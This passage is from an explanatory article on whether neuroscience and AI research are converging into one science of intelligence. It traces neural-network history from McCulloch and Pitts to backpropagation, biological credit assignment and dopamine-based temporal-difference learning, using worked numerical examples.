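# Are neuroscience and artificial intelligence research becoming one science of intelligence?

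## What it would mean for the two fields to converge

Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system, and artificial intelligence (AI) research designs and studies machines that learn, reason and act. Researchers in the two fields have exchanged ideas since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published what is widely considered the first paper on neural networks. Some researchers now expect a single science of intelligence that would explain intelligent behaviour in both brains and machines. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), by the Stanford applied physicist Surya Ganguli, makes the fullest recent case for it. Others doubt that the fields are moving that way. In October 2026 the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter published an interview, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, with an illustration of two trees growing apart.

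Neuroscientists work at many scales, from molecules and single cells to networks of cells and whole brains. NICHD's *About Neuroscience*, a page from a US government health institute, describes the aim as understanding how the nervous system produces and regulates emotion, thought, behaviour and vital functions such as breathing and heartbeat. Neuroscientists also study how nervous systems develop and what goes wrong in disease. Much of this work has little to do with intelligence.

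AI researchers mostly write programs, train them on data and test them on tasks. The description of the journal collection *How Can Neuroscience Contribute to the Development of General Artificial Intelligence?* defines AI as the study of techniques that let machines "learn, reason, and act to achieve goals". Many in the field eventually want to build a system that can do anything a person can, and they may do so without finding out how people do it. Other AI researchers work on interpretability, which means studying finished systems, somewhat as a biologist studies an organism, to learn what the internal parts do.

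### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a cell that transmits signals to muscles, glands or other neurons. Most neurons have a cell body, dendrites that receive signals, and an axon that carries electrical impulses away, in some cells for about a metre. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron communicates with another, as BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012) explains. The evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion neurons in the human brain, according to Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), although the usual figure is 86 billion. Ganguli puts the number of synapses at roughly one hundred trillion.

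An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset and y is the output. Each weight represents a synapse but leaves out most of its detail. In an earlier essay for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), Ganguli pointed out that a single synapse in the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory of recent events, contains a chemical network of hundreds of types of molecules.

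Training sets the weights. Leaving out the offset and the function f, a unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and −0.2 has an output of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.7. A standard training rule changes each weight by a small step size times the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.47 and −0.165, and the output rises to about 0.39. Training a large network means repeating such corrections over huge numbers of examples and up to billions of weights.

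In a network with many layers, the error at the output does not directly show which earlier weights caused it. This is the credit assignment problem. Engineers solve it with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Brains face a version of the same problem. When a tennis player mishits a ball, some synapses must change and most must not, and neuroscientists do not know how the brain finds the right ones.

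### Marr's three levels of analysis

Whether a brain and a program can have the same explanation depends on the kind of explanation. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, David Marr (1982) separated three kinds, using a supermarket cash register as his example. Marr began as a theorist of the brain and moved to the AI laboratory at MIT because he could not learn from recordings of single neurons what the visual system was for.

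The top level, the computational level, describes what a device does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr held that only addition meets these conditions.

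The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register might store prices as decimal numerals and add them from right to left, carrying a digit when a column exceeds nine. It could instead use binary numerals and a different procedure and still produce the same bill.

The bottom level is the physical implementation. A transistor register and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure for carrying digits in quite different materials. Marr also cited a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which played noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

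The division was partly a matter of choice, since Marr (1976) had earlier counted four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. The levels are also not fully independent. In a later chapter of *Vision* (1982), Marr acknowledged that neurons may not be able to carry out the best method for a task easily, so the brain may use a "poor man's version" instead. He suspected that people judge an object's shape from its shading in this way, because a computer could solve the exact equations in simple cases but a network of neurons probably could not. Knowing the ideal solution to a problem therefore does not reveal which solution a brain uses.

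### The argument for one science

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for unification runs as follows.

1. Neuroscientists and AI researchers both study systems that learn from data.
2. Some principles of learning and computation hold whatever the system is made of.
3. Researchers in each field now build and probe models that researchers in the other can use.
4. Therefore one science should cover both brains and learning machines.

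In *Are brains and AI converging?*, an excerpt from a 2024 book, the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski stated a strong form of the premise about learning. He wrote that both kinds of research rest on the same principles: many highly connected parts working in parallel, shaped by data and experience. The likeness goes back to the designers of early networks, who took from neuroscience the idea that learning happens at the connections. But the premise covers only part of neuroscience, which studies the circuits that keep a person breathing as well as those that learn a language.

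The claim that some principles do not depend on materials draws on Marr's top level. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since only aerodynamics explains why feathers are shaped as they are. Ganguli's best example concerns training. A network's error can be treated as the height of a landscape with one dimension for every weight, and training moves downhill on it. High valleys where training could get stuck are extremely rare, because a point is the bottom of a valley only if the ground rises in every direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be one in four with two weights, about one in a thousand with ten, and practically zero with a billion. The real directions are not independent, but the mathematics of complex physical systems leads to a similar result, in which most flat places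 are saddle points with some way down.

That reasoning is not specific to silicon, so it shows what a general principle would look like. But applying it to a brain requires assuming that synapses change to reduce some overall error, and whether they do is an open question.

Supporters of the premise about shared models can point to ideas passing between the fields in both directions. *NeuroAI*, the opening essay of a 2024 series in The Transmitter, described two linked programmes under that name, in which scientists use artificial networks as models of the brain and engineers adapt findings about the brain to build better AI. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) likewise describes a history in which breakthroughs in each field make advances possible in the other.

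Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Chemists and physicists share quantum mechanics and still work in separate departments. *On a scientific discipline once named AI* lists a discipline's subjects, and the methods for exploring them, as one of two things that shape it. A supporter must therefore also show that the shared principles cover enough of what both groups want to know, and that both groups would accept the same evidence for them.

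Ganguli's essay is partly an attempt to fill that gap with a programme of work. He proposed four routes:

- **Physics applied to learning.** Researchers would use the tools that explain how large-scale properties emerge from many interacting particles to explain how abilities emerge from many interacting weights. The landscape argument belongs here.
- **Neuroscience as a source of clues for AI.** Brains, on Ganguli's figures, need far less data and energy than current AI systems, and they make fewer bizarre errors. He would look for the reasons in child development, in the brain's division into specialised regions and in its tolerance of slow, unreliable parts.
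- **Neural algorithms in quantum hardware.** Atoms take the place of neurons and particles of light the place of synapses. Physicists can build a Hopfield network this way, a 1982 model of memory that recovers a whole stored pattern from a fragment, and Ganguli reports that the quantum version stores memories more robustly than the original.
- **Digital twins of the brain.** These are models fitted to a particular brain or brain area, on which scientists can try out experiments and treatments first.

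The routes differ in how much they would unify the two fields. A theory of learning that held for both brains and machines would give the fields a common explanation. A quantum memory chip would be engineering inspired by biology, and it could succeed without revealing anything new about brains.

### Four things that could converge

Sejnowski wrote in 2024 that the conceptual frameworks of AI and neuroscience are converging. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a January 2026 paper he wrote with Fellous, Cauwenberghs and two others, described the two fields as only loosely connected. Both statements can be true, because fields can converge in any one of their tools, questions, explanations or institutions without converging in the others.

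Tools are the easiest thing for the two fields to share. Neuroscientists use DeepLabCut to track animals' movements automatically, and they use machine learning to sort recordings from very many neurons. The Transmitter's NeuroAI essay excludes such uses from its definition of NeuroAI on the grounds that they are no different in kind from using AI to predict how proteins fold. Biochemists' use of AI programs has not made biochemistry a branch of AI.

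Questions converge when researchers in both fields are stuck on the same problem. Credit assignment is a good candidate. Backpropagation carries error information back through every layer of a network, whereas a synapse can respond only to signals physically present around it: the activity of the two neurons it joins, the strength of neighbouring synapses, and chemical signals of reward or error. In a 2018 Stanford HAI essay, Ganguli proposed that physiologists, theorists and engineers should work on the problem together, since the brain's rule might also let computer chips learn with less internal communication. The two fields may still settle on different answers, because the brain's rule could turn out to be one that no engineer would want.

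Convergence of explanations is the most demanding kind, because both fields would have to accept the same account of why a system behaves as it does. Marr's treatment of the retina shows how hard that can be even within one field. He believed that part of what the retina does is filter the image, roughly by blurring it slightly and then picking out the places where brightness changes sharply. A colleague built a silicon chip that performed the same filtering, and Marr wrote that the formula for the filtering, the retina and the chip are similar at the most general level of description. He was content with the formula as a description of what the retina does, but he conceded that a retinal physiologist would want to know how the cells compute it, and that a chemist who studies receptors would hardly see its relevance.

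Marr and Ganguli do agree on one test of understanding. Marr complained that early AI researchers had mistaken working programs for theories, and that often nobody could tell whether a program would handle a new case except by running it. Ganguli borrows a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a system when we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. By that standard, a network that predicts a brain's activity may still explain very little if the network is as hard to understand as the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November that neuroscientists are divided over whether foundation models, large networks that predict brain responses, will help them understand how brains work.

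The two fields could converge in their institutions, meaning the training programmes, journals, conferences and funders that decide who works with whom. Ganguli called in 2018 for students who combine something of the computer scientist, the neurobiologist, the psychologist and the mathematician. New ventures are easy to find, such as the journal *AI and Brain*, which Tommaso Dorigo announced in *Understanding Intelligence Across Artificial and Biological Systems* (2026). A new journal shows that its founder expects readers, but it would be better evidence of convergence if people from both fields published in it and cited one another. Citation studies so far suggest that the link between the fields is growing but uneven. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports the growth, while Fontaine's *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial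 Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) found that AI techniques tend to stay within the subfield of neuroscience where they arose.

### Three possible outcomes

One possibility is a full merger, in which students would train in a single science of intelligence before specialising in brains or machines. A sign of this would be journal reviewers accepting, without special justification, experiments on trained networks as support for claims about the cortex, and experiments on mice as support for claims about networks, because such inferences had usually held up. The shared explanations would also have to extend to Marr's middle level, which means that brains and machines would have to use similar procedures as well as face similar problems. A realistic merger would probably cover learning, perception and decision-making, and leave subjects such as breathing, epilepsy and chip manufacture to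 medicine and engineering.

The two fields could also share a core theory while remaining distinct, as ornithology and aircraft design share aerodynamics. Ganguli noted in 2018 that birds produce thrust by flapping and aircraft with engines, but both get lift from the shape of the wing, and the same laws govern both. An ornithologist and an aircraft designer can use those laws without reading each other's journals. For intelligence, the evidence would be a law, stated without reference to cells or chips, that correctly predicted a new measurement in both animals and machines, such as how fast errors fall as experience grows. Researchers would have to make the prediction in advance, because a formula flexible enough to fit each case separately afterwards would prove little. Beyond the shared theory, the two groups would still use different methods and want the knowledge for different purposes.

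The fields might instead stay separate and trade tools. Neuroscientists would analyse their data with AI and engineers would occasionally take an idea from biology, but neither group would need the other's theories. Steady progress in AI without recent findings from neuroscience would be evidence for this outcome, as would general laws that held for artificial networks but not for animals. The difference would show when a result in one field turned out to be wrong. If the fields shared a theory, the other field would have to revise its work too, whereas a borrowed tool would keep working. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex inspired the convolutional network, a widely used design for recognising images. If physiologists discarded that model tomorrow, the networks would recognise images just as well.

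## 1943 to 1989: a common origin and a separation

McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper was about what a nervous system can compute, given how its cells behave. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* describes it as the joint work of a neuropsychiatrist, McCulloch, and a mathematician, Pitts. In 1945 John von Neumann drew on the same ideas in his report on EDVAC, one of the first designs for a modern computer. HeAlloted a whole chapter to whether the machine was enough like a brain, and the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's paper, according to The Transmitter.

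By 1989 the study of brains and the building of intelligent machines had separated twice. First, AI researchers gave up learning networks in favour of hand-written programs. Then, when researchers returned to networks in the 1980s, they relied on a training method that nobody had found in a brain.

### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

A neuron either fires a full impulse or does not fire at all. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, saw that this makes it resemble a statement in logic, which is either true or false. They assumed that a neuron fires when enough of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, that one active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop it, that the only delay worth counting occurs at the synapse, and that the wiring never changes. In modern notation:

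N(t) = 1 if E(t − 1) > θ and no inhibitory synapse was active at t − 1; otherwise N(t) = 0

Here N is 1 when the neuron fires, t is time measured in synaptic delays, E is the number of active excitatory synapses and θ is the threshold.

Suppose a neuron has one excitatory synapse from each of two cells, A and B, and a threshold of 1. If neither cell fires, E is 0. If only one fires, E is 1, which does not exceed the threshold. If both fire, E is 2 and the neuron fires one step later, so it computes "A and B". With two synapses from each cell, either cell alone brings E to 2, and the neuron computes "A or B".

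McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons, even without loops, can compute any logical combination of recent inputs, provided the answer is "false" when all the inputs are inactive. They applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if the touch lasts longer. In their net, the "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active in both of the last two steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor has just been active, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and inactive two steps ago. A brief cold touch therefore triggers only the "heat" neuron.

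They also showed that indefinitely many different nets can compute the same function, a point Marr later made with his cash registers.

Later physiology has undermined the model. The science historian Matthew Cobb called it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, because nervous systems are not wired that way. His example was a maggot neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the body stretches, so its firing rate conveys an amount rather than a yes or no. Dendrites also do more than collect inputs for the cell to add up. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, which can make the combined effect of several inputs larger than their sum. A single branch of a human dendrite can compute exclusive-or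 ("one or the other but not both"), which no single McCulloch-Pitts neuron can do.

McCulloch and Pitts had foreseen some of these problems. They proved that their results would still hold if inhibition only raised a neuron's threshold, or if the threshold changed after the neuron fired. They also knew that learning alters real nervous systems. They showed that a larger net with fixed connections could imitate a net that learns, but said that this did not explain learning. The model failed as a description of neurons, but its theorems about what threshold units can compute remain true.

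### The perceptron and the turn to symbolic AI

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that learning takes place at the synapse, and that a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together. Frank Rosenblatt built adjustable connections into a machine, the perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958. According to Quanta Magazine, it read a series of holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right.

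A perceptron unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the usual textbook form, each weight changes by the step size times the error times the input. Take a unit with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, a fixed threshold of 1 and a step size of 0.3, and train it to compute "and". When both inputs are 1, the total is 0.5, so the unit outputs 0 although the correct answer is 1. The error is 1, and both weights rise by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.6. The total is now 1.1, so the unit outputs 1. It still outputs 0 when only one input is on, because 0.5 and 0.6 are both below the threshold. After one correction, the unit computes "and", a gate that McCulloch and Pitts had to design by hand.

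The same unit cannot learn exclusive-or. It would have to stay off when both inputs are 0, so its threshold could not be negative. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, but their sum would have to be at or below it, which is impossible because both weights would be positive. A middle layer of units solves the problem. One unit can compute "or", another can compute "and", and the output unit can fire when the first is on and the second is off. But the perceptron rule does not show how to change the weights leading into a middle layer, because nobody has specified the correct answers for the units there.

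In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of single-layer perceptrons. The Transmitter and the Popular Science article *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* both date the first long slump in funding from that book. Quanta Magazine gives more weight to slow computers and a lack of money, which is compatible with the first explanation. In a 1989 article for Popular Science, the journalist Naomi Freundlich attributed the revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules.

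Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the program derives conclusions from them. For example, a medical program might include the rule that a certain fever with a certain rash suggests measles. These programs needed no theory of neurons, so their designers could ignore physiology without falling behind, and physiologists learned little about cells from them. The two fields first separated because symbolic AI looked more productive, though no one had shown that brains and machines work on different principles.

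### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Neuroscientists continued to record from cells, and AI researchers later adopted one of their findings. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were studying single cells in a cat's visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. Spots of light had produced no response. After several hours with one cell, they inserted a slide with a black dot on it into their instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The cell was responding to the moving edge of the slide, not to the dot.

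In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) distinguished two types of cell by what they respond to. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* summarises the distinction. A simple cell has separate regions that respond to light and to dark, and most simple cells respond strongly to an edge at one angle and place. A complex cell also responds best to one angle, but it still responds when the edge shifts position.

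Hubel and Wiesel suggested how the wiring might produce this. As *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* explains, a simple cell would receive signals from several cells in the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Each of these cells responds to its own patch of the visual field, and the patches lie along a line. A complex cell would then combine signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions.

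Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a working network, described in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). He doubted that physiological experiments alone would ever reveal how brains recognise patterns, and he hoped that a network with the same ability would provide a clue. He also had a practical motive, because existing machines could read printed characters but made mistakes when a character appeared in a different position.

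His network alternates layers of two kinds of unit. S-cells, modelled on simple cells, each detect a feature at one place. C-cells, modelled on complex cells, respond if any nearby S-cell for that feature is active. If the input is a letter A, some S-cells detect the peak at the top and others detect the joins at the sides. The C-cells signal that these features are present, with less detail about where. S-cells in the next layer respond only to a particular arrangement of features, and after three such stages one C-cell responds to an A anywhere in the image.

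The S-cells for one feature form a sheet that covers the whole image, and all the cells in a sheet have identical weights. The first S-layer has 24 sheets of 16 by 16 cells, each with 25 excitatory inputs from the image. That makes 153,600 connections but only 600 different excitatory weights. The network learns without anyone supplying correct answers. After each image, the program picks the most active S-cells, at most one per sheet, strengthens their active inputs, and copies each cell's changes to the rest of its sheet.

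Fukushima simulated the network on a computer and showed it the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each. It learned to tell them apart even when he shifted them, distorted them or added noise. It could also learn all ten digits, but only with carefully adjusted settings. He attributed this to the small number of sheets, but his computer did not have enough memory to test a larger network.

In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. These networks use the same design with a different training method. "Convolution" refers to sliding one small set of weights across the whole image.

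| Feature of the networks | Basis in the brain | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit receives input from a small patch | Cells in the visual cortex respond to small parts of the visual field | Carried over |
| Feature detectors feed units that tolerate shifts | Simple and complex cells | Carried over |
| Many stages, from edges to whole objects | Hubel and Wiesel proposed the early stages; Fukushima guessed at the rest from recordings in monkeys | Partly carried over, partly conjecture |
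| Identical weights at every position | Fukushima did not know whether real synapses develop this way | Engineering |
| Training by backpropagation (convolutional networks only) | None known at the time | Engineering |

Fukushima also knew that Hubel and Wiesel's scheme was not quite right, since some complex cells receive input directly from the relay station, but he adopted it as a description of the main flow of signals. Engineers thus took a simplified and partly outdated theory and added a form of weight sharing for which they had no biological evidence. The resulting convolutional networks worked well enough that neuroscientists later used them to predict activity in the visual cortex.

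### Hopfield's memory network

Physics helped to bring neural networks back. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores memories in the connections between units, in keeping with Hebb's idea. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions. To store a pattern, the weight for each pair is set to the product of their values. Every state of the network then has an energy:

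E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the values of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum counts each pair once.

Storing the pattern (+1, +1, −1) in three units gives a weight of +1 between the first and second units, and −1 between each of them and the third. The stored pattern has an energy of −3. If the network starts with the second unit wrong, at (+1, −1, −1), its energy is +1. The second unit takes the sign of the sum of its weighted inputs, 1 + 1 = 2, so it flips to +1. The energy falls to −3, and the network has recovered the stored pattern. When units update one at a time, no update can raise the energy, so the network always settles, although with too many stored patterns it may settle on the wrong pattern.

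The proof that the energy never rises requires equal weights in both directions. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, trace this condition in related networks to the physics of magnetic materials, where physical law guarantees that two particles affect each other equally. Two neurons that connect in both directions do so through separate synapses, each of which changes on its own, so their weights need not be equal.

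### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train the middle layers that had defeated the perceptron. The smallest possible case has one input x, one middle unit h and one output y:

h = w × x and y = v × h

If x is 1, w is 0.5 and v is 0.8, then h is 0.5 and y is 0.4. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the later weight v rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, as under the older rule. To find the change in w, the algorithm passes the error back through v. The middle unit's share of the error is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so w rises by 0.1 × 0.48 × 1 = 0.048. Together, the two changes raise the output from 0.4 to about 0.45. In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this step layer by layer, so every weight is corrected in proportion to its effect on the error.

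Accounts differ slightly on whether this idea came from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine writes that it was not directly based on the brain. Paul Werbos, who had worked out the method earlier, described the wider body of mathematics in *The Brain as a Neurocontroller* (1994) as "initially motivated by neuroscience" and then developed through engineering. Both accounts can be right, since a question about brains may lead someone to a method that copies nothing from them.

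### Crick's objection

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had turned to studying the brain and knew the new networks well. He had co-written a chapter for *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 volumes in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave a longer account of backpropagation. But in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) judged most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects".

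One difficulty is that most synapses pass signals only one way, as McCulloch and Pitts had noted in 1943, so an error at the output has no obvious way back through the connections that caused it.

The cortex does contain many separate connections that run from later areas to earlier ones, and these might carry the error. But in the small network above, the error had to be multiplied by 0.8 on its way back because v was 0.8. In the brain, a return synapse would likewise need the same strength as a separate forward synapse, and would have to keep matching it as learning changed both. Researchers call this second difficulty the weight transport problem. A standard network also finishes its forward calculation before it starts the backward one, and the brain does not obviously alternate in this way while it is seeing and acting.

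Crick's complaint was about the brain, not whether the networks were useful. He said in an interview that ideas based on the newer, more brain-like style of computing would probably become more and more useful, though nobody could be sure. His objection still marks the second separation, because AI researchers now had a method that worked on deep networks, and its strongest critics thought a brain could not use it.

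### Learning without copied weights

In the 2010s, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed feedback alignment as an answer to the weight transport problem. The method sends the error back through fixed random weights, and training still often works because the forward weights gradually come to match the random ones.

To see how this works in the small network, suppose the error returns through a weight of −0.3 instead of 0.8. At first w falls when it should rise, and the output gets worse. Once w is below zero, h is negative, and the ordinary rule for v begins to lower v too. Eventually v also becomes negative. It then has the same sign as the feedback weight, and from then on the corrections to w reduce the error. Training ends with w near −1.1 and v near −0.9, whose product is the required 1. A simple network therefore does not need exact symmetry. As Gierlich and colleagues point out,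 however, feedback alignment is known to perform poorly in deeper networks.

They propose a rule by which the weights of real synapses might come to match. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and the synapse from A to B is stronger. B will then tend to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Both synapses lie between the same two neurons, so the timing of the impulses is available at each. Under the rule, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, and strengthens when the order is reversed. The stronger synapse weakens more, and the two weights converge on their average. If only the return synapse follows the rule, its weight converges on the forward weight, as backpropagation requires.

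In simulations, the rule worked during normal learning and in deep networks that classify images. It needs neurons that connect in both directions and fire somewhat randomly. At least the second condition is easy to meet in a brain. But the result shows only that synapses could solve the problem this way.

### Where a brain might keep its errors

In a 2020 review called *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues suggested that feedback from later areas changes the activity of earlier neurons, and that the size of this change can serve as the error. Each synapse could then learn from a difference in local activity, without a separate error signal. The title has since become the name for the hypothesis that brains learn by some form of backpropagation.

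Later models vary in where the difference arises. One group of theorists places it inside single neurons. The large neurons of the cortex receive sensory signals mainly on dendrites near the cell body and feedback mainly on a distant tuft, so the two streams can stay separate until the cell compares them. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes an early model of this kind, which still needed separate phases of activity with and without the teaching signal. In the model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, the error is the difference between excitation from above and inhibition from neighbouring cells, and this signal was enough to train networks with several layers.

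Other theorists propose that separate neurons carry the errors. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulated a cortex with one population of cells for signals and another for errors. They based the connections between areas on measurements from monkeys. Their main evidence for error neurons is that cells in people, monkeys, mice and birds respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. Their network learned continuously, without separate phases. They report that the models they tested with errors inside dendrites did not scale beyond two brain areas.

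These models counter the claim that no plausible circuit could approximate backpropagation. There are now several such circuits, but they rely on different cells, and they cannot all be right.

### Evidence from living tissue

The most direct experiment so far comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT. Earlier researchers could not say which correction a neuron should receive, because nobody knows how one neuron contributes to an ordinary skill. According to a March 2026 account from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Harnett's team got around this by linking eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display and giving the mouse a sugary reward when some of those neurons became more active and others less. The team therefore knew in advance the correct change for each neuron.

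The mice learned the task within a week, while the team used a microscope to follow activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites. A single reward signal broadcast to the whole area could not produce this pattern, because it would be the same for every neuron. When the researchers suppressed the signals at the dendrites, the mice failed to learn.

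This is strong evidence that the cortex can send different corrections to different neurons, but weaker evidence for backpropagation. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so they were like output units, for which even a perceptron is given the correct answer. The experiment did not show an error passing back through further layers of neurons in proportion to the strength of the connections between them. Harnett left open how similar the brain's method is to backpropagation.

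A second experiment concerned the synapse. In one approximation to backpropagation, a network first settles on a prediction and then on the actual outcome, and each synapse changes according to the difference:

change in weight = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

Here x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, the minus sign marks the prediction, and the plus sign the outcome. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the rule in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the sending and receiving neurons together for a fifth of a second at a time, at a low or high level in each half, and measured the synapse's strength half an hour later. In the predictions below, low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2.

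| Activity in the two halves | Change the rule predicts | Measured strength (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | +3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

Under a simple Hebbian rule, constant high activity should have strengthened the synapse most, but it had no clear effect. Jang and colleagues conclude that their results support backpropagation in the neocortex, the large outer part of the mammalian brain. This conclusion goes further than their data, because they recorded from the hippocampus of very young mice and imposed the activity themselves, and no animal was learning. The rule approximates backpropagation only if the surrounding circuit supplies a prediction and then an outcome, which they did not test.

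Other parts of the brain may solve credit assignment differently. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, mapped connections in a region that songbirds use to learn their songs. The wiring matched a model in which the bird varies its song at random and strengthens the connections that produced successful variations. The model requires a reward signal, usually thought to be dopamine, but doesn't send errors backwards through layers. Such methods learn more slowly than backpropagation in large networks because a single reward carries little information about which of the many connections contributed to the result.

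Researchers have therefore partly answered Crick's objection. They have shown that local rules can approximate backpropagation without copied weights, and that neurons in at least one area of the mouse cortex receive individual corrections. They have not shown that any brain calculates errors through several layers. To do so, they would have to follow neurons several synapses away from the output and find that the correction each one receives changes when the connections in between are made stronger or weaker. A 2025 survey, *The brain as a blueprint*, still calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible", and according to a 2026 survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, no alternative yet matches its combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware.

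## From 1990: dopamine and the mathematics of reward learning

Brains and machines match more closely in how they learn from reward than in backpropagation, which brains may not use. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, motivation and movement, across large parts of the brain. In the 1990s a few researchers who followed both fields noticed that many of these neurons fire almost as if they were calculating the error in temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method of training machines with rewards. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the resulting theory the "quintessential example" of theory and experiment advancing together in neuroscience. The theory matters for a science of intelligence because it concerns the procedure a brain follows as well as the problem it solves.

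### Learning from surprise

The mathematics of reward learning began with experiments on animals. Suppose a rat has learned that food follows a light. If a sound then accompanies the light, and the same food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, known as blocking, in the 1960s. The food follows the sound as closely as it follows the light, so closeness in time cannot be enough for learning, and the food must also be unexpected.

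In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. In their formula, each experience changes an association in proportion to the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. But the formula treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot represent when the reward arrives. It also does little to explain how a rat that reaches a dead end in a maze could learn that its mistake was a turn many steps earlier, a problem known as credit assignment across time.

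Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to continuous time in the 1980s. In TD learning, every moment has a value V, an estimate of all the reward still to come. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give the error as:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward received, V(t) is the current estimate and V(t + 1) is the estimate one step later. The later estimate uses newer information, so any mismatch shows that the earlier one was wrong. The learner can therefore correct its estimates at every step without waiting for the final outcome.

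For example, suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. All values start at zero, the discount is 1, and each correction is half of the error. The time before the light keeps a value of zero because the light comes on unpredictably. On the first trial, the only error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the juice, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

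| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

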